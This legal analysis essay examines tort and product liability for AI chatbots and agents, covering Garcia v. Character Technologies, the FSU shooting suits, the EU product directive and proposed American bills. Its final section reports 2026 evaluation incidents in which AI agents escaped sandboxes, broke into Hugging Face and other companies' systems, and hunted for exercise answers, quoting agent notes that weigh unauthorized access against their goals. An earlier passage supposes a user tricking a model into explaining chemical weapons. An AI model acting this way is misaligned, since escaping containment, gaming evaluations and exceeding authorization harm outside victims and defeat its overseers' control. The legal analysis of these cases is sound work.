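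Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that no duty to warn required it to do anything that might have stopped him. In a later filing, Joshi argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

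The phrase "duty to warn" covers two duties here. A manufacturer must warn its customers about hidden dangers in its product, so a family might claim that OpenAI should have told parents that long conversations could weaken ChatGPT's safeguards. A warning to users would not have helped Chabba, because the gunman was the user. Chabba needed someone to alert the police, and people generally have no legal duty to do that for a stranger. Florida's courts have been reluctant to make an exception even for therapists. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), an appeals court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a man whom his patient later killed. Florida has since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police.

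A person who answers questions about ammunition and busy times on campus without suspecting anything is guilty of no crime, although IBTimes UK put the human comparison in its strongest form with the headline *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'*. A court would have to read the whole conversation and decide when a reasonable person would have become suspicious. If that point came before the last useful answer, the human-equivalent test would favor Joshi, since a reasonable person would have stopped helping even if they had no duty to call the police. Joshi could also reach the same result with a negligent design claim, by arguing that OpenAI should have built a system that recognized the combination of questions, whether or not an ordinary person would have noticed it.

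Florida filed its own suit on June 1, 2026, which NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes as the first by a state against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers. The suit accuses the company of failing to warn users and of aiding and abetting mass shooters. The second accusation will be harder to prove, because aiding and abetting normally requires the helper to know about the wrong. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that in September the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures. To grant that request, a court would have to judge how the company works. The human-equivalent test could not lead to such an order, because it offers only compensation for one chatbot's bad answers.

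### When the model was careful and the company was not

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should always ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing a model that might be dangerous, not whether the model itself acted reasonably. He supports this with cases in which comparing the model to a human would excuse a careless developer.

In one of them, a model wrongly calls a mushroom edible because its developer attached a faulty database. Ramakrishnan would ask only whether the developer chose the database carelessly, though he accepts that free speech may protect the developer even if it did. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable.

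In another case, a user convinces a model that she wants to defend against a chemical weapon and so tricks it into explaining how to make one. The model asks as many questions as a reasonable person would have asked, so a human who did the same would not have been careless. But the developer had no monitoring system, and a reasonable system would have flagged the user's messages as sinister. A victim of the weapon should be able to recover damages from the developer for failing to monitor.

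Ramakrishnan also argues that the human comparison could encourage developers to choose the wrong precaution. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model's hacking skills. The developer can train the model to refuse when it detects bad intentions, which stops 60 of them, while the other 40 succeed by hiding their intentions. Or it can have staff check each user's identity and then let the model answer freely, which stops 80. The model helps the other 20 despite signs of their bad intentions. If the developer pays only when a person who acted as the model did would have been careless, it pays for none of the 40 attacks under the first plan but all 20 under the second, so it has a reason to choose the plan that allows twice as many attacks. Ordinary negligence claims would correct this only if victims of the first plan could prove that a careful developer would have checked identities.

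In Ramakrishnan's last case, one chatbot stores a suicidal user's warning signs, but the next chatbot never receives them. He points out that even if a court treated all the chatbots on a website as one agent, the developer could reduce its liability by putting them on separate websites, although it would know just as much about the user.

These examples show that the human-equivalent test should not replace claims against careless companies, but they are a weaker objection to a test that leaves those claims available. Abbott would keep strict liability as the default, and MacCarthy would keep claims for defective products. Rhode Island's H 8052, however, would let a developer defeat even an ordinary negligence claim by proving that its system met the human standard. The developer of the deceived model could use that defense against the victim of the chemical weapon, even though it had no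 monitoring system. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore a good reason to remove the defense from the bill.

### Harms that negligence leaves out

Judging only the company has a serious disadvantage, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem". Negligence law protects people mainly from bodily injury and property damage. A victim who suffers another kind of harm may have no claim even if the developer was obviously careless.

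Suppose a developer carelessly releases a chatbot that has sexual conversations with a child, and the child suffers severe emotional distress. An adult who had those conversations could be liable for intentionally causing the distress. But the developer usually owes no duty to avoid causing distress carelessly. Courts make exceptions for people who see a close relative killed or who are themselves in physical danger, and for a few relationships, such as that between a mortician and a grieving family. They have rarely extended these exceptions to people who buy or use a product.

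A similar gap leaves a stranger unprotected when an AI agent defrauds them to keep its user's business profitable. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a stock trader who also trains parrots. One of his parrots escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the market, and someone who hears them buys shares and loses money. Because the loss is purely economic, the trader owes the listener nothing, even if he carelessly left the cage open and could have foreseen the loss. Current law treats the developer of the dishonest agent the same way.

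Comparing the agent to a human shows why this seems wrong. The agent deceived someone to get his money, which would be fraud if a person did it, whereas the parrot was not trying to persuade anyone to do anything. False imprisonment law leaves a similar gap when a store's AI system wrongly locks a shopper in.

A general duty to prevent such harm would go too far. A programming teacher would face lawsuits whenever a former student used programming to commit fraud. A developer that retired an old model might have to compensate users who had grown attached to it. Some users described grief when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, but few people would think the company had legally wronged them by replacing a product.

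### Ramakrishnan's two reforms

Ramakrishnan would fill the gaps with a new but limited duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a comparable human did it. The defrauded stranger could then sue if the developer had carelessly failed to test its agent for dishonesty. A more limited version of the duty might apply to others in the supply chain, such as a testing firm.

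He gives several reasons why developers should owe this duty. Many have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior, and governments may have regulated less because of those promises. A developer is also more closely connected to the fraud than the programming teacher is, because it created both the agent and the agent's tendency to deceive. And New York's highest court has already allowed a similar claim involving a human employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), it let the victim of an employee's fraud sue an investment bank for negligent supervision, although the loss was purely economic. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud.

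The analogy with *Moore* is imperfect because the bank allegedly had warnings about one particular man, while a developer may know only that its models sometimes deceive people in tests. Ramakrishnan thinks that knowledge makes fraud foreseeable enough, and it probably does for an agent that handles money. A wrong that no model has committed before is less clearly foreseeable.

Legislators have already used a similar comparison. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to plan for serious risks, including some in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a crime if a human did it. In California's law, the crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Neither definition entitles victims to compensation, but both show that lawmakers can use the comparison to describe what a company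 should prevent.

Ramakrishnan's second reform would make a developer's carelessness easier to prove. Normally, a judge ends a negligence case before it reaches the jury if the victim has no evidence that the defendant was careless. Courts make an exception for accidents that seldom happen without carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that the fall itself was evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to a model that behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as by encouraging a user's suicide. The jury would hear any evidence the developer offered in its defense, but could find the developer careless from the model's behavior alone.

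Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or as conduct that violates a clear safety expectation of users or outsiders. Ramakrishnan also considers defining it by the developer's intentions, so that a chatbot would malfunction if it did what its developer had specifically tried to prevent. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

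The rule might not change the result of many trials, since Ramakrishnan expects victims of very bad behavior to find evidence of carelessness in the company's files anyway. But finding it costs money. The architect lost $40,000 when the agent deleted her plans. If she needed a $60,000 expert to explain how a careful developer would have tested the agent, she would be better off not suing. Experts may also be reluctant to testify, because many have worked for the leading developers, own shares in them or need access to their models. If a court accepted that people clearly expect an agent not to delete a stranger's backups, she could reach a jury without an expert.

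### How much of the human-equivalent test comes back

Both reforms bring the comparison with an imagined human back into negligence law, but they give it a smaller role, as the defrauded stranger's case shows.

| Rule | What the stranger must show | What happens if the developer was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A duty of care, which usually does not exist, and the developer's carelessness | He loses |
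| Ramakrishnan's duty and malfunction rule | Conduct by the agent that would be fraud in a human | He loses if the jury believes the developer was careful |
| The stronger malfunction rule | The same conduct | He loses only if the developer proves it was careful |
| Human-equivalent test | The same conduct | He wins |

Under Ramakrishnan's reforms, the comparison determines which harms the developer must guard against and which cases a jury can hear, but not who wins. In practice, this limit may matter little when a model has done something terrible. Jurors who have read a chatbot's messages encouraging a child to die may find it hard to believe that its developer took reasonable care, whatever its engineers say about their tests.

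The reforms also share some of the test's difficulties. To decide whether an agent did the equivalent of fraud, a court has to distinguish a lie from a mistake, and the company holds the logs. But Ramakrishnan finds the test least workable for deciding whether a model was careless, so he uses the human comparison only for intentional wrongs and crimes, and judges ordinary carelessness by the company's conduct. For obvious failures that would not be intentional wrongs, he can rely on the safety expectations of users and outsiders, which a court can apply without imagining an employee.

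The reforms help victims least when a careful developer's model does something seriously wrong. Suppose a developer tests its sales agent as thoroughly as anyone knows how, and the agent still lies to a customer and takes his savings. If the jury accepts the developer's evidence, the customer gets nothing from the developer, although a shop whose human salesman told the same lie would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised him perfectly. Ramakrishnan accepts this result because he worries that stricter liability would hold back useful models, but the argument from substitution supports making the developer pay. Better testing would make such cases rarer, but the remaining victims would find it harder to prove that the developer had done anything wrong.

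## Whether an AI system is a product or a service

Strict liability can apply to defective products but seldom applies to services, so product liability can compensate some victims even when the company was careful. This would not help the customer who lost savings to a well-tested sales agent, because product liability generally covers injury and property damage but not pure economic loss. When an AI system physically injures someone, however, whether it counts as a product or a service can decide the case.

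### What counts as a product

American courts often start from section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). The section, discussed by the defense-side legal blogger Bexis (2023), defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Services are not products, even when a business sells them. A comment on the section supports courts' refusal to impose strict liability when the complaint is about information rather than the object that carries it.

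A chatbot shares features with each category. People subscribe to it much as they pay for electricity, it does work that a person might do, and it mostly delivers information.

The definition is partly a policy choice. Section 19 also excludes human blood and tissue, even though they are tangible (Congressional Research Service, 2014). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that courts developed product liability to serve the needs of each era and should classify new technology on the same basis.

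The best-known case on whether information is a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two readers needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The court said that a printed book may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from writing about anything that could lead to an injury, such as cutting trees or keeping bees. It also refused to make an exception for how-to books about dangerous activities, because it saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books.

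Several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges in *Winter* did not object, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass. The judges suggested in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product.

Suppose a forager photographs a mushroom and an app wrongly calls it edible. Like the compass, the app is an instrument, but it answers in words, as the encyclopedia does. Reutiman would avoid this problem by treating information as a product, since goods such as GPS devices already combine information and product.

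*Winter* may also protect AI companies less than it first appears. Putnam had bought finished copies of a British book and had neither written nor edited it. A company whose model composes an answer is more like the book's authors than its publisher, and the court did not consider whether those authors were liable.

### One wrong answer judged three ways

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the chatbot in her pharmacy's app whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes, and a week later she is in the hospital with a bleeding stomach. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a competent pharmacist would have warned her.

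| How the court treats the answer | What she must prove | When she loses |
|---|---|---|
| As the output of a product | The chatbot is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the bleeding | The design was reasonably safe, or the court decides that her complaint is about information |
| As a professional service | A competent pharmacist would have warned her, and a warning would have prevented the bleeding | A competent pharmacist could have given the same answer |
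| As published information | Something more than carelessness, such as fraud or a guarantee that the information was accurate | In most cases |

The human-equivalent test would treat the answer as a professional service, so she would not need to know how the chatbot worked.

A product claim would require more technical evidence. Strict liability applies most strictly to manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a cracked neck. But every copy of a model is the same, so her claim would probably concern the chatbot's design. In many states she would have to identify a safer design, perhaps a chatbot that checks a database of drug interactions before it answers. Ramakrishnan points out that several product liability rules are close to negligence despite the word "strict".

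Even so, product liability sometimes holds a company to a higher standard than the human-equivalent test does. Suppose the woman's two drugs are dangerous together, but the danger isn't in any textbook yet. The pharmacy chain's records of three million customers show the pattern, and for $20,000 a year the chatbot could check those records and prevent $300,000 of injuries. The woman would lose under the human-equivalent test because a pharmacist could not have known of the danger. Under product liability, the chatbot is probably defective because it lacked an inexpensive feature that would have prevented her injury.

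The opposite can happen too. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong answer about ibuprofen because of a rare failure that no known design would prevent. She could win under the human-equivalent test because a competent pharmacist would have warned her, but she might lose a product claim in a state that requires her to prove a safer alternative design existed.

A victim would therefore do best with both claims available. MacCarthy would allow both, but Rhode Island's H 8052 gives developers a complete defense when their systems perform as well as people, which could defeat the product claim over the unpublished danger.

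### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, which sent him romantic and sexual messages. Another character he talked to claimed to be a licensed therapist. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he had fallen in love with. He spent more time alone in his room and quit the basketball team, but his real therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

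In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right then. The character encouraged him to come, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to assume Garcia's account was true. They argued that the app was a service. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies also argued that strict product liability does not apply to software because it is not a tangible good.

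On May 21, 2025, Conway allowed the product claims to proceed only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as saying "Uhm". Conway treated these as complaints about design. She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a pedestrian claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver who hit him, and a Florida court held that the app was a product. The pedestrian's claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

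The distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's replies, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that its developer has trained to be affectionate. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, distinguishes a lawnmower without a blade guard, which is defective whatever it communicates, from a chatbot built to keep a lonely teenager's attention using manipulative language, which is defective because of what it says.

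Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But almost any harmful reply depends on some design choice, so this reasoning could bring most complaints about a chatbot's words back into product liability. If later courts separate design from words more strictly, victims may have to argue about menus and age checks when their real complaint is about the messages. Under the human-equivalent test, a court could ask what would follow if an adult had sent those messages to a 14-year-old.

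### The claims against Google

Conway also allowed Garcia's claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. Character Technologies' founders had developed a language model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start the company, and Google later supplied it with computing services. A component maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective.

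Goldman fears that this reasoning would make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it, and that developers would therefore stop supplying outsiders. The ruling is somewhat narrower than that. Conway said that the company's use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough on its own, and she relied on allegations that Google had contributed its own technology and tailored its services to the company's needs. But a developer that supplies a defective model could still be liable without tailoring anything.

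The claim that Google had aided and abetted the company depended on what Google knew. Conway accepted that Google employees' earlier warnings about the model could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. Google might later have shown that the company had fixed the problems. Still, if a developer's internal warnings can be used as evidence against it, it has a reason to write down fewer of them.

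Conway also allowed Garcia's negligence claims, on the ground that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. One of these claims relied on a Florida law against intentionally simulating sexual activity online for a child. The law applies to "a person", but Conway allowed the claim without deciding whether anyone at the company had done or intended what the chatbot did. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

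The case settled in January 2026. As a result, no jury considered whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### After *Garcia*

Other courts remain divided. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. In *K.G.M.*, a California case about social media addiction, the judge held that social media platforms are not products, as SCOCAblog reports. The product claims never reached the jury, but the plaintiffs won on negligence.

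The coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco could produce a more direct answer. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI can cite K.G.M., but California trial judges do not have to follow each other's rulings.

Ramakrishnan argues that product liability cannot replace negligence, even if AI systems are products. Product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something. Suppose a developer keeps a model for its own use and has it recruit customers on message boards. The model tells a man with psychotic delusions that his brother is plotting against him, and the man attacks his brother. The developer has not sold or distributed the model, so the brother has no product claim. He could sue for negligence, or under the human-equivalent test if a person who sent those messages would have been liable.

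Ramakrishnan also worries that product law focuses jurors on a product's design when the fault lies elsewhere. Suppose an employee who reviews suspicious conversations ignores an obvious plan for a cyberattack. The model's design may be faultless, and a jury that has to compare designs could miss the careless review. And because courts developed product liability largely to protect consumers, it can fail to protect people who never bought or used the product. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of fertilizer used in the bomb. They lost their product claim partly because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

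He is still open to a strict product liability rule for a few extreme malfunctions that are themselves evidence of carelessness, such as a chatbot confirming an obviously psychotic user's delusions.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. It also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims.

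That argument raises the question of whose speech a chatbot's words are. The chatbot has no rights of its own. Conway cited a case in which an appeals court dismissed a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company's lawyers called that case "misplaced" because it did not deal with listeners' rights. Goldman adds that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, and that the companies Garcia was suing have their own speech rights.

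EFF, a digital rights group, argued in the case that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that the output should not count as speech because a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent.

Character Technologies relied mainly on its users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. The people who wanted to read it had rights under the US Constitution, even if the foreign governments that sent it did not. Dobson Santiago argues that users likewise have a right to read a chatbot's answers, whether or not the chatbot or its developer counts as a speaker.

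Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Goldman considers her clearly wrong, because speech is words strung together. His argument is persuasive, since a reader can understand and use a sentence without knowing what produced it. But speech can still give rise to liability, as it does in cases of fraud, defamation and bad medical advice.

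Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that chatbots can defame people, but he thinks Garcia would probably have lost because her son's death allegedly resulted from what the chatbot said. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that target the content of speech. Few rules survive this test, which requires the government to use the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling purpose.

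If that argument covered all harmful advice, it would also rule out malpractice claims that depend entirely on what a doctor said. The Supreme Court recognized in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that states may continue to allow such claims. It is harder to decide which chatbots a court should treat like doctors.

### A human speaker's defenses

In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026), who works for the free-speech group FIRE, compares AI with humans to argue for limiting liability. He argues that the law should protect a chatbot's answer if it would protect the same words in a book or from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, and the visitor drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the taunts did not make the man liable, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide for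 himself whether to jump.

MacCarthy would also let AI companies use a human speaker's defenses, which seems fair. If courts compared an AI to a human when deciding whether its conduct was wrongful, but not when considering defenses, they would treat machines more strictly than people. But the defenses depend on which human the court imagines. Tone accepts that a psychiatrist owes patients a duty of care. The woman with the bleeding stomach has a claim if the pharmacy's chatbot is like a pharmacist, but probably has none if it is like a stranger on a bus.

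The comparison with a stranger fits a question about a leaky roof better than it fits months of intimate conversation. It also fits Sewell's case poorly because he was a minor. Tone acknowledges that a stranger who coaches someone through a particular bank robbery may be liable too, but he doubts that developers can usually foresee such conversations.

He also worries that developers will make chatbots refuse whole subjects. A developer cannot check each of a chatbot's answers the way a newspaper can check every sentence before printing it. An employer cannot check everything its employees say to customers either, but it is still liable for their careless advice. The developer and the employer differ in scale. A pharmacy that fears a lawsuit can train its staff, but the developer of a general chatbot may find it cheaper to block all questions about drugs.

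Tone thinks these concerns are much weaker when an AI system acts instead of speaking. An agent that deletes an architect's plans expresses no idea to her, so a court can apply ordinary tort law. The same model may both answer questions and delete files, so the court would have to consider what it was doing when it caused the harm.

Online companies have another defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which generally prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum when a user posts dangerous advice, but probably not a company whose chatbot composes the advice, because the law excludes anyone who helped create the information, even in part. A chatbot that only quotes a web page has a better case. The defense also conflicts with a claim that the chatbot's words are the company's own protected speech,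 since Section 230 covers only information from someone else. In *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), a federal court refused to apply Section 230 to a chat service that had paired a child with an adult, because the complaint was about how the service matched its users.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled part of the debate by legislation. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not it runs on the user's own device. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider a system's ability to keep learning after release. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

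The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely. This would help the woman with the bleeding stomach, who could not explain how the chatbot had produced its answer.

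The directive would not help the architect, because it covers the destruction of data but excludes data used for professional purposes, and her plans were for work. It does not cover pure economic loss either. The human-equivalent test could cover both kinds of harm if the law would make a human liable for them.

In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat pain with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice, not in the physical paper. The new directive's preamble still excludes information from the definition of a product. A court will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad answer is more like the horseradish advice or more like a software failure. The second view seems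 better when the user relies on the software to work out the answer, as the pharmacy's customer did.

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The new rules apply to products put on the market after that date, and products already on the market remain under the 1985 rules. Germany's government approved a draft law in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can.

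### American bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. Victims could sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and developers could not use their contracts to escape liability. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Durbin leaves the Senate at the same time, so if the bill lapses, Hawley or another sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

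The Future of Life Institute's model bill offers states a broader rule for the most capable systems. It would treat a frontier model as a product, even if the company delivers it as a service, and the model's harmful outputs as part of that product. This would remove the distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and its ideas. The First Amendment would still apply, so companies would probably challenge the rule as soon as a court applied it to a chatbot's words.

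The victim would still have to prove a defect. A court would consider the developer's testing, security and monitoring, and whether a person could realistically have intervened in time. These factors partly address Ramakrishnan's criticism that product law neglects how companies behave, but they also make the bill more like negligence law. If a developer failed to keep its records for at least six years, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

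The bill forbids the defense that a model acted autonomously and provides that an AI model is not a legal person. It does not compare an AI's conduct with a human's. It would preserve other legal claims, so a state could adopt both this bill and the human-equivalent test.

### Different rules for different harms

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that treating all AI as a product, all AI as a service or all AI as immune from liability would usually be unworkable. They would instead apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the system and the harm. They also think the difficulty of seeing inside a model matters less than many scholars suppose, because a court can often judge a design, or whether a company acted reasonably, without knowing how the model reached its decision.

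Suppose a car with a built-in AI assistant brakes too late and hits a cyclist. Later, the assistant tells the driver that her chest pain is nothing to worry about. It also reads her a passage from a published guidebook, whose mistaken directions send her into a flooded road. The cyclist could bring a product claim over the brakes, and a court could compare the medical advice with a professional's. The car company would have a good argument that it was in Putnam's position with the guidebook, since it had not written the passage.

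This approach fits the accidents better than a single label would, but it gives lawyers more to argue about. If the assistant had paraphrased the guidebook and left out its flood warning, the driver would argue that the company's software wrote the directions, and the company would argue that it only passed on a book. Abraham and Sharkey themselves leave open whether tort law can apply such different rules to what looks like one subject, especially since tort law has moved toward a more uniform standard of care for centuries.

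## AI models that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. The victims would struggle to bring a product liability claim, because the companies were running the models themselves and had not sold them to anyone for these tests. But a person who knowingly did the same things could be guilty of a crime. Both companies also published some of what the models wrote as they worked, so a court applying the human-equivalent test would have more evidence than in most AI accidents.

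### The intrusions

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had deliberately switched off safeguards that protect its public products and put the models in a closed environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and broke in to get them.

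OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes AI agents that were supposed to work separately but left messages for one another. Of the exercises they discussed, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents found login details for Hugging Face accounts online, ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, and copied some private data to a public page. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but many kept going because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

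Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected its own models to it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, a database and internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped altered software to its users. OpenAI also found that the models had entered four accounts on other services.

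The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three break-ins. On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth, from January. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the environments were connected to the internet.

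| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Maintained that it was in a simulation |
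| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that the model then took unauthorized actions.

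### Employees in the agents' place

To apply the test to OpenAI, a court would imagine a team of employees who must solve the same exercises in a lab without internet access. They get out, use other people's passwords to enter Hugging Face, and search it for the answers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a person who knowingly broke in like this would certainly violate the act. Victims can also sue under it if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating a break-in counts towards that amount.

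The agents' notes are strong evidence of intent. One wrote that using the login details was "arguably unauthorized", but weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. A third then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An employee who left notes like these could hardly claim to have thought Hugging Face had given permission. Different agents found the passwords, broke in and gave the go-ahead, but that would not matter much, because an employer is liable for all of its employees.

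It is less clear whether the agents were acting within the scope of employment. They were trying to complete their assigned exercises, and an employee who breaks the rules to finish a job is normally still doing that job. But OpenAI wanted to measure the models' hacking skills, and a stolen answer was useless for that purpose. An employee who steals the answers to a training exam is arguably serving only himself, unlike a salesman who lies to close a sale for his employer. Some agents strayed further from their task, including one that noted it had "diverged" from its exercise to help what it called the swarm.

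If a court looked only at the agents' purpose, OpenAI might therefore have a defense. The reasoning in *Bushey*, the case of the drunk sailor who flooded a dry dock, leads to a better result. Breaking into the wrong computer is a characteristic risk of running hacking tests with the safeguards off, so the company that runs the tests should bear it. Anthropic's case is easier because its models never stopped working on their assigned exercises.

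### A false briefing

Suppose a manager gives a demolition crew the wrong address and tells them the owner has agreed, and the crew knock down a wall of the house. They have committed no crime, because they honestly believed they had permission, but their employer has to pay for the wall. If they hear a family eating breakfast inside and carry on, they can no longer rely on what the manager told them.

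An employee who received Claude's briefing would be in a similar position. If he believed that every computer he could reach was part of a simulation, he would not have intended to enter anyone's system without permission, so he would not be guilty under the federal act. He might still be liable for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with another person's belongings and generally does not require the wrongdoer to know that he lacked permission. Under *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a victim in California must show that the interference harmed the computer system or its owner's use of it. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted could probably show that.

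Opus 4.7 knew that this company was real but assumed it was taking part. Human security testers can make that mistake too. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers who had entered a county courthouse at night under a contract with the state's court administration. The county objected that the state had no right to authorize the break-in, but prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The testers at least had a contract, while Opus 4.7 relied on a shared name and its ability to reach the company's systems. Anthropic found that the model almost never questioned this assumption. A person who behaved the same way would certainly be careless, though perhaps not a criminal.

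Mythos 5 is the most difficult case. It recognized early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It needed a phone number to open accounts, so it tried to find money to pay for one. Anthropic acknowledged that a human participant making these efforts would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

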